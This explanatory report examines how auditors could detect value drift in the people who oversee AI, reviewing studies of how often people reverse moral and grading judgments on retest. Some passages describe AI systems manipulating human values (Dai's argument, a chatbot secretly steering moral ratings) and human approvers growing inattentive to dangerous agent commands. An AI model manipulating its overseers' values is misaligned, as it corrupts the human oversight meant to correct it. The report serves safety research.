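# How much human moral judgments vary on their own, and how large a change shows value drift in the people who oversee AI

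## Why drift in human overseers is hard to see

An overseer is anyone whose judgments go into approving, correcting or training an AI system. Companies and regulators rely on overseers because nobody can write down in advance everything an AI system should and should not do. This assumes that overseers' own standards stay the same, or change only for good reasons. Their standards may instead undergo value drift, a lasting change in what a person values that comes from exposure or influence and not from reasons the person would endorse. Value drift is hard to detect by asking an overseer the same moral questions twice, because people change many of their moral answers within days even when nobody has tried to influence them.

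### What overseers do

Some overseers rate outputs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes the common training method, in which people give feedback on a model's answers and developers train a second model to predict those preferences, then use its predictions as the reward when they train the first model further. Other overseers write constitutions, documents that set out how a model should behave, which developers now also use to generate training material. Still others apply rules to finished work. *Reliability of AI Agents* (Zhang and Esposito, 2026) describes a recruitment firm whose reviewers watched 2,611 recordings of job interviews conducted by an AI system and scored each against a nine-part rubric.

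A third job is approving actions in advance. Claude Code, Anthropic's AI agent for writing software, can ask the user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of these requests, and by June about half of the active users of the command-line version had written standing rules that let some commands run without asking. Anthropic also commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work, and one permission request in each session showed a plainly dangerous command. Testers blocked it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% when the command appeared early in a session to about 5% when the tester had already answered 50 or more requests. Anthropic has since made an automated check the default, first in Claude Code and then in most of its apps, so people have fewer individual actions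 to approve.

These figures come from a company arguing for its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code. But the drop from 17% to 5% happened within a working session, far too quickly for anyone's values to change. More likely, people stopped reading closely. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that this is a general problem and that oversight wears down the attention and skill it requires. Approval records are therefore poor evidence of value drift. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* reports that experienced users let the agent run without approving each step and also interrupt it more often. Their oversight would look looser if measured by approvals but tighter if measured by interruptions.

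### Where the worry about values comes from

The worry goes back to two 2018 posts by Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on AI safety, both listed on the AI Alignment Forum's *Human-AI Safety* page. Machine-learning systems are known to perform badly on inputs unlike those they learned from, and worse on adversarial examples, which are inputs deliberately chosen to make the system fail. Dai saw no reason to think human values are exempt from this problem. People formed their moral reactions in a fairly narrow range of situations, and outside that range the reactions may be close to random.

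An AI system could take people outside the range without meaning any harm. It might give them new powers faster than their moral thinking can adapt, or options as hard to resist as an addictive game. If someone asked it to help work out what they really value, its search for good arguments might turn up one that is wrong but extremely persuasive. Dai also worried about deliberate manipulation, which is harder to defend against than to carry out. An attacker can check whether the target has accepted the new values, so an AI system can learn to manipulate by trial and error. A defender has to tell manipulation apart from useful discussion, and nobody has a clear test for that.

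Some researchers who replied thought the analogy was weaker than it looks, because people can reason explicitly and often notice when an argument leads to a conclusion that feels wrong. Dai answered that reasoning and gut feeling can err in the same direction, and that a safeguard that works tolerably against other humans would probably fail against something much better at persuasion. Another respondent asked how a person's values can be mistaken at all if those values are themselves the standard. This is a real problem for measuring drift, because there is no independent standard to judge the overseer against. One can only compare the same overseer at different times and ask whether that person would endorse the reasons for any change.

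In 2018 this was an argument by analogy, but there is now some direct evidence. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had 53 people rate how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, then discuss four of the cases with a persuasive chatbot and four with a neutral one. Participants didn't know that the persuasive chatbot was instructed to argue for leniency when their rating was above the midpoint and for strictness when it was below. Among the 47 who returned two weeks later, the ratings that the chatbot had pushed towards leniency averaged 7.5 before the conversation, 7.0 immediately after it and 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings of the cases discussed with the neutral chatbot showed no significant change on average. One reason for caution is that the persuasive chatbot always pushed towards the middle of the scale,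 and extreme ratings tend to move that way anyway when people are asked again. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled out this explanation.

There is less evidence from outside the laboratory. Sharma and colleagues examined 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that the exchange could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. They illustrate the three with a person deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. The person might come to believe, wrongly, that the land is scrub. Or they might know the facts but yield, under pressure they do not notice, to the view that economic needs outweigh the forest. Or they might keep both facts and values straight but send an AI-written letter that expresses neither. Only the second case resembles value drift. Severe cases of any kind appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.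 But the researchers rated conversations individually for their potential to distort, so the ratings cannot show whether anyone's values were different a year later.

Some proposals would make the exposure much longer. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have defended the idea, described on EA Forum's *Long reflection* page, that once humanity has made its survival reasonably secure, it should spend a long time, perhaps centuries or more, working out what is of value before doing anything irreversible. *For A Deep Reflection* argues that something like this need not take so long, because AI could do enormous amounts of the thinking. People would then settle their deepest views in sustained contact with AI. *The Long (Self-)Correction* is less optimistic, and lists human failings that seem hard to fix even with AI's help.

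### Asking the same question twice

In an audit of overseers, an auditor checks whether their judgments have changed by asking them about a set of cases, waiting, and asking about the same cases again. Since the cases are identical, a different answer must come from the person or from the circumstances in which they were asked.

Suppose an overseer judges whether an AI system should have acted as it did in each of 100 cases, then judges the same cases a week later and reverses 14 answers. These reversals could come from someone who spent the week with a persuasive system and came to care less about, say, privacy, or from someone who had an ordinary week and found 14 of the cases close enough to go either way.

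The auditor does not know how often people reverse their judgments when nothing has influenced them. If they typically reverse 2 cases in 100, the overseer's 14 reversals are striking, but if they typically reverse 14, the result gives no reason for suspicion, though it could still include a small real change. This ordinary amount of change, measured by questioning uninfluenced people repeatedly, is called the noise floor. Below it, nobody can tell real change from chance.

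### Variation that averages out and variation that does not

If five overseers rate how acceptable an AI system's action was and give it 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7 out of 10, the average is 5. The standard deviation, which is the typical distance of the scores from that average, is about 1.4 points. It is calculated by squaring each distance, averaging the squares and taking the square root. Researchers often express changes in standard deviations so that they can compare changes measured on different scales.

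Five overseers might rate an action 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7, where higher ratings are more permissive. When they rate it again a month later, their new ratings, in the same order, might be 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, or they might be 5, 3, 6, 4 and 7. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1 that expresses how closely two sets of scores go together. It is 1 when everyone keeps their relative position exactly, and 0 when high scores in one set go with neither high nor low scores in the other. The first set of new ratings has a correlation of 1 with the old ones, even though every overseer has become one point more permissive. The correlation for the second set is only 0.5, although the average has not changed. An auditor who looked only at the correlation would pass the first group and worry about the second, which is the wrong judgment if the concern is an influence acting on all the overseers.

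The 5, 3, 6, 4, 7 pattern is random variation. The ups and downs have no common direction, so they cancel out as you average over more people, cases or occasions. The 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 pattern is systematic variation, a change in one direction that no amount of averaging removes.

In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers at Duke University rate a research idea from 0 to 10 and then rate it again, typically about three weeks later. The researchers didn't know they would see the idea again. Reliability between the two ratings was 0.59, measured with a statistic similar to a correlation, except that it also falls when everyone's ratings shift together. Individual ratings varied so much that the authors would confidently treat a change in one person's score as real only if it exceeded about 4.4 points, nearly half the scale. Averaging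 over all 63 people cancelled most of this variation. The mean rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of true values that fits the data reasonably well) from −0.12 to 1.01. Although the title refers to drift, the interval includes zero, so the result is also compatible with a group that was inconsistent but did not drift.

Averaging did not solve this problem at the recruitment firm. Zhang and Esposito found that two reviewers scoring the same batches of interviews differed by 0.79 standard deviations because one was consistently stricter. When the stricter reviewer joined, the AI interviewer's scores appeared to level off. After correcting for each reviewer's severity, Zhang and Esposito found that the AI's reliability had risen by 0.53 standard deviations between March and August. Scoring ten times as many recordings with the same two reviewers would not have removed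 the error. Zhang and Esposito could estimate the difference between the reviewers and subtract it because both had scored the same batches.

Value drift that pushes overseers in a common direction would be systematic, so averaging doesn't remove it. But averaging also doesn't remove the effects of a reworded question, an afternoon when the whole team is tired, or growing familiarity with the questionnaire. An auditor who finds a change above the noise floor can conclude that something shifted the overseers' answers, but needs further evidence to identify the cause.

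### False alarms and missed drift

An auditor can raise a false alarm by reporting drift that hasn't happened, or miss a real change in an overseer's values. The recruitment firm faced the same two errors when judging its AI agent rather than its overseers. Zhang and Esposito point out that a firm that compares raw scores over time can mistake the effect of a new reviewer for a decline in the agent, or keep trusting an old evaluation after the agent has changed.

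A false alarm may cause a good overseer to lose their job and lead a company to discard sound judgments. It can also make later audits less reliable, because overseers who learn that changed answers get them into trouble have a reason to memorise their old ones. They also have a reason not to change their minds when they should.

Unnoticed value drift does its damage through training. Mitchell and colleagues describe a loop in which tired overseers approve too easily, developers treat the approvals as success, and the system comes to produce whatever they approve. Their concern is inattention, but the loop would work just as well with overseers whose values had shifted, and it would be harder to catch. They also suggest planting known errors in an AI system's output to see whether the overseer notices. This test catches someone who has stopped reading, but an overseer with changed values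 might read a planted error carefully and sincerely approve of it. User approval may give no warning either, since Sharma and colleagues found that conversations with more potential to distort a user's judgment received higher approval ratings than the baseline.

With a fixed set of questions, an auditor can reduce false alarms only by missing more real drift, and vice versa. Suppose uninfluenced overseers reverse their judgments on about 14 cases in 100. An alarm set at 10 reversals would go off for most of them. An alarm set at 30 would almost never go off by mistake, but more often than not it would miss an overseer whose expected number of reversals had doubled to 28. Using more cases and more overseers eases the trade-off, because random variation averages out. But an auditor can't choose a sensible threshold without knowing how often people reverse themselves when left alone.

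## How often people reverse a moral judgment when asked again

When people rate a hard moral dilemma twice, a week apart, about one answer in seven switches sides. People almost never switch when a case has an obvious answer. Few researchers have measured this directly. When Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong wrote *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (2022), they knew of only one earlier study that had set out to do so. Much of the other evidence comes from psychologists checking the reliability of their questionnaires.

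### The same dilemmas a week apart

That earlier study, *Once a Utilitarian, Consistently a Utilitarian?* (Helzer, Fleeson and colleagues, 2017), tested 122 adults with sacrificial dilemmas, stories in which someone must sacrifice one thing of value, usually a life, to save others. In the best-known example, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track where it will kill one. Participants said yes or no to the sacrifice in five dilemmas, then answered the same five again at least eight days later. The researchers averaged each person's answers within each session and found a correlation of 0.66 between the two sets of averages (the test-retest correlation). Helzer and colleagues concluded that moral judgment is robustly consistent, since people who were relatively willing to approve of sacrifices in one session usually still were in the other.

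An average can stay the same even when people reverse their answers, though. Suppose someone approves of the sacrifice in the first two dilemmas and rejects it in the other three. A week later they approve of it in the third and fourth and reject it in the rest. They have reversed four of their five answers, but their score is still two approvals out of five. Measuring how often people reverse a judgment therefore requires comparing their answers case by case.

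Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 288 people from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys, to judge the same six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, the main character could cause one death so that five others would live. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it", with "neither" in the middle. The researchers changed the characters' names the second time so that participants would be less likely to notice that they had read the stories before.

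A rating shift is any change in a rating between the two weeks, and a reversal is a shift that crosses the midpoint. Participants shifted 49% of their ratings and reversed 14%. In another 11% of cases, they moved onto or off the midpoint, taking a side in only one of the two weeks. In the remaining 24% or so, they stayed on the same side but became more or less sure. Most reversals were large. They averaged 3.56 points, while the smallest possible reversal is two points (from 3 to 5, for example) and the largest is six.

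| Dilemma | Shifted | Reversed | Test-retest correlation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A surgeon kills a healthy patient to get organs for five others | 30% | 8% | 0.61 |
| Someone pushes a large man off a footbridge to stop a railway car | 48% | 10% | 0.72 |
| A mother smothers her crying baby to keep a group hidden from soldiers | 51% | 12% | 0.74 |
| Someone makes a noise that draws a shark towards one swimmer and away from five | 55% | 16% | 0.62 |
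| A hostage kills a fellow hostage so that the others can escape | 55% | 16% | 0.66 |
| Someone diverts poison gas from a room with five workers to a room with one | 56% | 20% | 0.55 |

The correlations average 0.66, and Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that Helzer and colleagues had found the same value. The two results are less similar than they look, because Helzer and colleagues correlated each person's average over five yes-or-no answers, while Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong correlated ratings of a single dilemma.

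The correlations are also a poor guide to which judgments people reversed. The surgeon case had the fewest reversals of the six but the second-lowest correlation, presumably because most people firmly reject killing a healthy patient. A correlation depends on whether people keep their positions relative to one another, and when nearly everyone gives a similar answer at first, a few changed answers are enough to lower it sharply. An auditor who relied on correlations would therefore count the surgeon case among the least stable judgments in the set.

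Of the participants, 46% reversed none of their six judgments, 33% reversed one, 16% reversed two, and the remaining 5% or so reversed three or four. Chance would produce nearly the same pattern even if everyone's views were equally firm. If everyone had the same 14% probability of reversing each judgment, about 40% would reverse none of the six. The actual figure is a little higher, so some people probably are steadier than others. But many of those who reversed none would have reversed at least one in a longer test. At the same 14% rate, only about 5% of people would get through 20 dilemmas without a reversal.

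Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong also checked whether people had become more confident the second time, which should have moved their ratings towards the ends of the scale. Among the shifts that stayed on one side of the midpoint, 45% went towards the ends and 55% towards the midpoint, so growing confidence doesn't explain them. When 241 of the participants answered a third time after another week, they reversed 12% of their second-week judgments.

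### Choosing who gets a kidney

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked the same questions many more times, because developers who train AI systems on people's moral choices usually collect those choices only once. Participants read about two patients who needed a kidney and chose which should get the only one available. Each session contained 60 pairs of patients, and participants could take part in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Most pairs were random combinations of features such as dependents, time on the waiting list and the years of life a patient would gain from the transplant, but six pairs appeared in every session. To make the repeats harder to spot, the researchers varied the order of the features and which patient appeared on the left.

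The study had two versions, both small, with 19 people analyzed in the first and 52 in the second. In the second version, each repeated pair of patients appeared twice per session. Three of these pairs had an obvious answer. In one, the first patient would gain 20 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years, while the other would gain five years, had no dependents and had waited three. Participants chose the first patient 99.2% of the time. The other three pairs were close calls. In one, the first patient would gain ten years and had an elderly dependent, while the other would gain 20 years but had no dependents and had waited less time. Participants' choices split 53% to 47%.

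Boerstler and colleagues defined stability as the share of occasions on which a person made their own most frequent choice, so someone who picked the same patient 8 times out of 10 was 80% stable. Average stability was 99.0% to 99.6% for the clear cases and 85.8% to 87.9% for the close calls. Only 5 of the 52 participants made the same choice every time on all six pairs. In the smaller version, the clear cases were again at least 99% stable. The intended close calls were 90% to 95% stable, but only one of those three pairs divided participants much.

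The researchers also used the answers to all 60 pairs. They fitted a statistical model to each session, used it to predict the person's choice for every possible pair of patients, and compared the predictions. In the larger study, models from two sessions of the same person agreed on 80% of pairs, and models of two different people agreed on 73%. Part of the disagreement between a person's sessions comes from fitting a model to so few answers. When the researchers applied the method to an artificial participant who always followed fixed rules, agreement between sessions was only 89%. The models of different people used data from all of each person's sessions, and the extra data probably made strangers look more alike by comparison. The gap between 80% and 89% is therefore a better measure of how inconsistent people were than the small gap between 80% and 73%.

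Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the exercise on a larger scale. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, which were about 45 hours apart on average. The patients now differed in up to eight features, and six pairs appeared twice in every session. The researchers designed these pairs to vary in difficulty. In the two easiest, seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, while in the two hardest, four features favoured each patient. On average, participants departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair, and did so least often on the two easiest.

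Even the easiest pairs here were less clear-cut than the clear cases in the earlier study. In one of them, one patient had almost everything against them, including two past serious crimes, but would gain five more years of life than the other patient. Someone who cares a great deal about years of life could reasonably hesitate between the two.

### Comparing the two kinds of figure

The 14% for dilemmas and the 14% for close kidney decisions measure different things. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong compared one answer with another, while the kidney studies compared every answer with the person's usual choice. The kidney studies' method gives a smaller number when people change their answers equally often.

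Someone who makes their usual choice 86% of the time will give different answers on about 24% of pairs of occasions. They can make the usual choice first and the other choice second, which has a probability of 0.86 × 0.14, or the reverse, which has the same probability, so the total is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14 ≈ 0.24.

For a whole group the figure is lower, because some people are more stable than others. Someone who always gives the same answer never disagrees with themselves, and someone who picks at random does so only half the time. If *m* is the group's average stability and *s* is the standard deviation between people, the average disagreement is 2*m*(1 − *m*) − 2*s*². In the close kidney decisions *m* was about 0.86 and *s* about 0.14, which gives 0.24 − 0.04 = 0.20. So if Boerstler and colleagues had asked about each close decision only twice, participants would have contradicted themselves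 about one time in five.

That is close to the result for the dilemmas. The kidney studies forced people to choose, while the dilemma scale let them answer "neither". If the 11% who moved onto or off that midpoint had been forced to pick a side, and had picked at random, about half of them would have counted as reversals. The total would then have risen from 14% to between 19% and 20%. This is a rough calculation about quite different cases, but it suggests that people normally contradict themselves about one time in five on hard moral choices when they can't abstain. The same conversion turns the 6% to 20% that Keswani and colleagues found into 11% to 32%, or somewhat less after allowing for differences between people.

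Measuring stability against a person's usual choice also makes people look more stable when they have answered only a few times, because the usual choice is whichever one they happened to pick most often. If someone answered by flipping a coin, their answers would match their usual choice 66% of the time on average over six flips, and 62% over ten. Participants who completed three sessions in the larger kidney study saw each repeated pair about six times, so a stability of 80% is only about 14 percentage points above what coin-flipping would produce.

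### Difficulty rather than haste

One explanation for the difference between clear cases and close calls is that people weigh up the considerations on each side, and that small passing influences decide the matter when the two sides come out nearly equal. Both kidney studies tested this with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for analysing choices between two options. The model assumes that a person attaches a weight *w* to each feature and adds up the weighted differences between patients A and B:

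log(probability of choosing A ÷ probability of choosing B) = *w*₁(A₁ − B₁) + *w*₂(A₂ − B₂) + …

A₁ and B₁ are the two patients' values on the first feature, such as years of life gained, and so on for the other features. A person will nearly always choose the same patient when the sum is far from zero, but the choice is nearly a coin flip when the sum is close to zero, even though the person's weights stay the same.

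Boerstler and colleagues estimated each participant's weights and found that, among the close calls, people were more stable when their own weights put the two patients further apart (a correlation of 0.43). This test is partly circular, because the researchers estimated the weights from all of a person's answers, including those to the repeated pairs. If someone keeps switching between two patients, the estimated weights will give the two about equal value. Keswani and colleagues avoided the problem by estimating the weights only from pairs that were not repeated, and they still found that people were less stable on decisions that were difficult for them according to the model. They also found that people whose choices depended on many features at once were less stable.

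Difficulty in this sense depends on the person as well as the case. On each of the close calls in the larger of the two 2024 studies, at least 15 participants never changed which patient they picked. A pair of patients that splits the group evenly may be an easy choice for someone who cares about little except years of life.

Haste explains much less of the inconsistency, because slower answers were no more stable. Boerstler and colleagues found average stability of 93.1% across all answers to the repeated pairs and 92.1% among those that took at least nine seconds. In the close calls, answers that went against a person's usual choice took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 for the rest. Keswani and colleagues also found slightly less stability with longer response times. Misclicks can't account for much either, since Boerstler's participants had to confirm each choice on a second screen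 and, for the repeated pairs, went back to change it less than 2% of the time.

One exception in their data is that, among participants with less stable answers, those whose apparent weights also changed a lot between sessions answered faster than those whose weights stayed similar. Inattention may partly explain the changes in the faster group.

This makes it hard for an auditor to choose which cases to use. Without outside influence, people rarely reverse their judgment of a clear case, so even a few reversals would stand out, but only a large change in values would cause them. A small change, such as an overseer coming to care somewhat less about privacy, would first affect close calls, where ordinary reversals are also most common. Boerstler and colleagues describe the same problem for developers who train AI on people's moral choices. Difficult cases reveal the most about where a person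 draws the line, but people answer them least reliably.

### Adding answers together

An auditor can try to reduce the effect of chance reversals by asking many questions and adding up the answers, so that reversals in opposite directions cancel. Helzer and colleagues found that this can work well. In two further experiments, with 130 and 327 people, each participant made 32 judgments across eight contexts, and the combined scores were almost perfectly consistent between contexts. This result does not show whether the scores would be as consistent from week to week.

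The evidence on summed scores over longer periods is mixed and comes mostly from questionnaires. The most widely used is the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which has 30 items and gives separate scores for harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two checks of its test-retest reliability, one that found correlations between 0.68 and 0.82 and another that found correlations between 0.46 and 0.75. Older measures of how people reason about moral problems have produced values from 0.44 to 0.72. Psychologists often treat 0.70 as adequate, but this is only a convention.

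Some of the spread comes from the questionnaires rather than the people. *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (Rehren 2020), a master's thesis that preceded the published study, reports that the team with the lower figures gave the same 137 people a second moral questionnaire over the same month. Its correlations ran from 0.66 to 0.87. The correlation for fairness, which both questionnaires score, was 0.46 on the first and 0.66 on the second. Since the same people answered both, the gap arose because the questionnaires measured their views on fairness with different precision, or measured different parts of those views.

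Adding up more answers doesn't always produce a stable score. *Moral expansiveness short form* (Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues, 2018) tested a scale on which people say how much moral concern they owe to each of ten beings or things, including a family member, a murderer, a dolphin and an apple tree. Among 307 people who answered twice, five weeks apart, the correlation between their two total scores was only 0.61.

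A likely reason is that summing removes only the variation that is independent from one question to the next. If someone in an ungenerous mood gives lower ratings to strangers, fish and forests alike, their total falls too. Within a single session, the ten questions had an internal consistency of 0.84, which estimates how strongly their total would correlate with the total from ten similar questions answered at the same time. If the only noise were independent from question to question, the total should have correlated at about 0.84 with itself five weeks later. The comparison is loose, because the 0.84 comes from a different group of people, and some of those asked twice may really have changed their views in between. But the result is what you would expect if people's answers to related questions tend to rise and fall together.

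Surdina and Sanborn (2017), in *Temporal variability in moral value judgement*, found direct evidence of this at the University of Warwick. They analysed answers from 66 psychology students who completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire six times in a single sitting of 20 to 25 minutes. The students answered with a slider instead of the usual six-point scale, which made it harder to repeat a remembered answer, and the order of the questions changed each time. The researchers subtracted each student's average answer to each question and looked for patterns in the remaining variation. They left out the first round because its average answers differed from those in later rounds. Such a difference would also matter in an audit, where the first round is normally the baseline.

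Surdina and Sanborn compared several explanations for the remaining variation. The best model had two additional sources of variation, one affecting answers about harm and fairness and the other affecting answers about loyalty, authority and purity. When a student's answers about harm went up from one round to the next, their answers about fairness tended to go up too. This model did better than the simplest explanation, that a student sometimes pushes every slider a bit further to the right. In a more complex model, the two groups of answers moved in opposite directions, but that model did not fit well enough to justify the added complexity.

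Surdina and Sanborn take this as evidence that moral values themselves fluctuate, not only the way people use a slider. The fluctuations were small, the participants were mostly women of about 19, and nobody knows whether the same pattern holds over weeks. If it does, ten questions about fairness would not give an auditor ten independent measurements. An overseer who answers all ten slightly more strictly than last month might seem to have changed values, when a temporary fluctuation has shifted all the answers together.

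### Whether volunteers and invented cases exaggerate the problem

All of this evidence comes from invented cases, and most of it from people paid a small fee. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong acknowledge that people may not take such tasks as seriously as real decisions, so their real moral judgments could be steadier than their survey answers.

The clear kidney cases are good evidence against simple carelessness. Someone who clicks at random will pick the wrong patient half the time, even when the right one is obvious. Participants in the larger of the two 2024 studies departed from their usual choice on at most 1% of clear cases, so they clicked at random on no more than about 2% of them. If they were equally careful with the close calls, random clicking would account for at most one percentage point of the departure rate there, which was around 14%.

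Some features of the studies probably make people's judgments look more stable than they are. The researchers excluded anyone who failed their attention checks. In the kidney studies they also excluded people who completed too few sessions, who are unlikely to be the most careful participants. Some participants must also have recognised a case, despite the changed names and shuffled features, and repeated their earlier answer.

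People did not reverse their judgments of sacrificial dilemmas more often than their judgments of ordinary moral statements. This counts against the objection that the dilemmas are unusually unstable because philosophers designed them to be hard. For the comparison, Rehren used data from 127 people who had completed the Moral Foundations Questionnaire three times over several years. Half of its items are general statements, such as that people should not do disgusting things even if nobody is harmed. Depending on the moral area, participants switched between agreement and disagreement on 13% to 20% of these statements over two and a half years, and on 10% to 15% over the following year. For the dilemmas, the figures were 14% and 12% over successive weeks. The comparison is rough because the intervals are so different, and some of the reversals over a period of years may reflect real changes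 of view.

The objection is still partly right, because the reversal rate depends heavily on the choice of cases. The same people who contradicted themselves on a fifth of close calls hardly ever did so on clear ones. An auditor therefore can't apply the 14% from the literature to an arbitrary set of questions about AI systems. The auditor has to measure the rate in uninfluenced people answering those particular questions.

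Overseers may also care more about their cases than volunteers care about trolley problems. An attitude is somewhat more stable when the person holding it sees it as based on moral conviction. This is true of opinions on subjects as different as alcohol and same-sex marriage, over periods from a few days to two months. But the effect is small and varies by topic, so moral conviction alone is unlikely to eliminate ordinary variation.

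None of these studies can show how people behave when a real patient will get or lose a kidney. Boerstler and colleagues and Keswani and colleagues both acknowledge that doctors might answer differently from lay people. The lack of real stakes matters less for an audit, because an audit also gives paid participants written cases in which their answers have no consequences. Overseers may be steadier in their actual work, but the auditor has only their answers to the audit, which are open to the same kind of variation. A more serious difference is that the volunteers had never allocated a kidney before, while an overseer may have judged thousands of similar cases under written rules.

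## How consistent trained raters are when they grade the same work twice

Overseers mostly grade work, and graders also contradict themselves. When people compare two AI answers and see the same pair again three days later, they prefer the same answer about two times in three. Experts with years of training repeat about nine in ten of their decisions when the evidence is clear, but they are much less consistent on borderline cases.

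### People who label text and compare AI answers

Researchers who build AI systems rarely check whether their annotators, the people who label training and test data, give the same item the same label twice. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported checking this.

They then had sixteen crowdworkers label 200 short texts twice, two weeks apart. There were 50 texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a post was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. The workers gave the same label 74% of the time. Individual workers ranged from 67.5% to 81.5%, so a few careless people can't explain the result. The texts were unusually hard, because the researchers had picked ones that earlier annotators disagreed about. Workers were about as consistent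 on the value-laden question of offensiveness (74%) as on whether one sentence followed from another (73%).

The closest figures for AI oversight come from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), in which people compared two chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten participants again judged 75 pairs in which they had originally preferred one answer. They preferred the same answer in 68% of pairs, with 74% agreement where they had first called it much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better.

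Not all of the other 32% were reversals, because a move to "about the same" also counted as a failure to repeat the preference. Someone answering at random, but choosing "about the same" as often as the study's participants usually did, would have matched about 41% of the time. With only 75 pairs, the true rate could plausibly be between 57% and 79%, and the gap between strong and slight preferences could be chance. That gap does fit the pattern for moral dilemmas and kidney decisions, where people mostly changed their minds on close calls. The researchers responded by training and testing their model only on the strong preferences, which gives a developer cleaner data but discards the close calls that an audit most needs.

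Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues looked for accidental repeats in existing data in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026). In one dataset, people had scored chatbot replies from 0 to 100. When the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points in 20% of cases. One person gave the same exchange of greetings scores of 10, 50 and 100, presumably because a greeting offers almost nothing to judge.

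In a second dataset, where people rated how harmful requests were, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13 points lower on average. The researchers conclude that inconsistency tends towards permissiveness. Another possibility is that careful raters put most of these requests high on the scale, which leaves careless answers more room to err downwards. Under either explanation, overseers who only became less careful could look in an audit as if they had become more permissive.

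Trained raters can be inconsistent even within a single session. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, asked annotators how similar two AI answers were, then repeated a few pairs later in the session with the order of the answers swapped. The second rating often differed from the first by one point on the five-point scale, but never by more. Other researchers waited months before having annotators rate the same items again. Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025), in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, had annotators rate how subjective a text was, and Sanders, Kriz and colleagues (2022), in *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification*, had them estimate how likely it was that an unclear image came from a particular kind of event, such as a wedding.

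| Study | People | Repeated items | Delay | Agreement with themselves |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qiu and colleagues | 8 | 3 each | Same session | 67% to 79% identical ratings |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | 10 | 75 in total | 3 days | 68% same preference |
| Abercrombie and colleagues | 16 | 200 each | 2 weeks | 74% same label |
| Gailit and colleagues | 2 | 250 each | 4 months | Correlations of 0.42 and 0.58 |
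| Sanders and colleagues | 5 | 60 each | 5 months | Average correlation of 0.79 |

The table can't show how delay affects consistency because its tasks differ too much. Abercrombie and colleagues describe two earlier studies that each varied the delay within a single task, one from minutes to days and the other from one week to a month. In both, people became less consistent as the delay grew. So an auditor who measures the noise floor over a week shouldn't use it to judge changes over a year.

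### Fingerprint examiners and pathologists

Trained professionals still sometimes reach a different decision when they repeat the same work. In *Repeatability and Reproducibility of Decisions by Latent Fingerprint Examiners*, Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues (2012) gave 72 examiners 25 pairs of prints that each had compared about seven months earlier. The examiners repeated 89% of their decisions that two prints came from the same finger and 90% of their decisions that two prints came from different fingers.

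Most of the changed decisions went to "inconclusive" rather than to the opposite answer. Examiners varied mainly in whether they thought a smudged print contained enough detail to support a conclusion. The changes were concentrated in certain pairs of prints, on which examiners were very inconsistent, while they were very consistent on others. The retest included four cases in which an examiner had wrongly matched prints from different people, and none of the examiners repeated the mistake. Four cases are very few, but they suggest that examiners catch some of their own errors when they compare the same prints again.

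The effect of difficulty is clearer among pathologists. In *Diagnostic Reproducibility* (2017), Jackson, Frederick and colleagues had 49 pathologists read the same 60 breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. The pathologists repeated 92% of their diagnoses of invasive cancer and 84% of their diagnoses of harmless tissue, but only 53% of their diagnoses of atypia, in which the cells look abnormal but are not cancerous. Atypia lies between harmless tissue and early cancer, so a slightly different reading in either direction changes the diagnosis.

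An overseer's 90% consistency could therefore be excellent or poor, depending on the cases. Even experts with long experience show a good deal of ordinary variation when they judge the same slides or prints twice. We can't tell from these figures whether training helps, because nobody gave the same material to untrained people.

### How exam boards check their markers

An exam board that compares essays from different years has a problem much like the auditor's. If the average score falls, either the pupils wrote worse essays or the markers became stricter. Boards can separate the two by having this year's markers score some essays from an earlier year, a method called trend scoring. The National Assessment of Educational Progress, which tracks the attainment of US pupils over time, uses it for written answers. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

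1. Senior markers agree on scores for a set of benchmark essays that illustrate each point on the scale. New markers practise on these until their scores match closely enough.
2. The board mixes essays from an earlier year into the new ones and hides the old scores.
3. Supervisors compare the old and new scores, looking both at the averages and at how many essays received exactly the same score.
4. If the difference exceeds a limit that the board set in advance, marking stops and supervisors retrain the markers. Essays scored since the last successful check may need scoring again.

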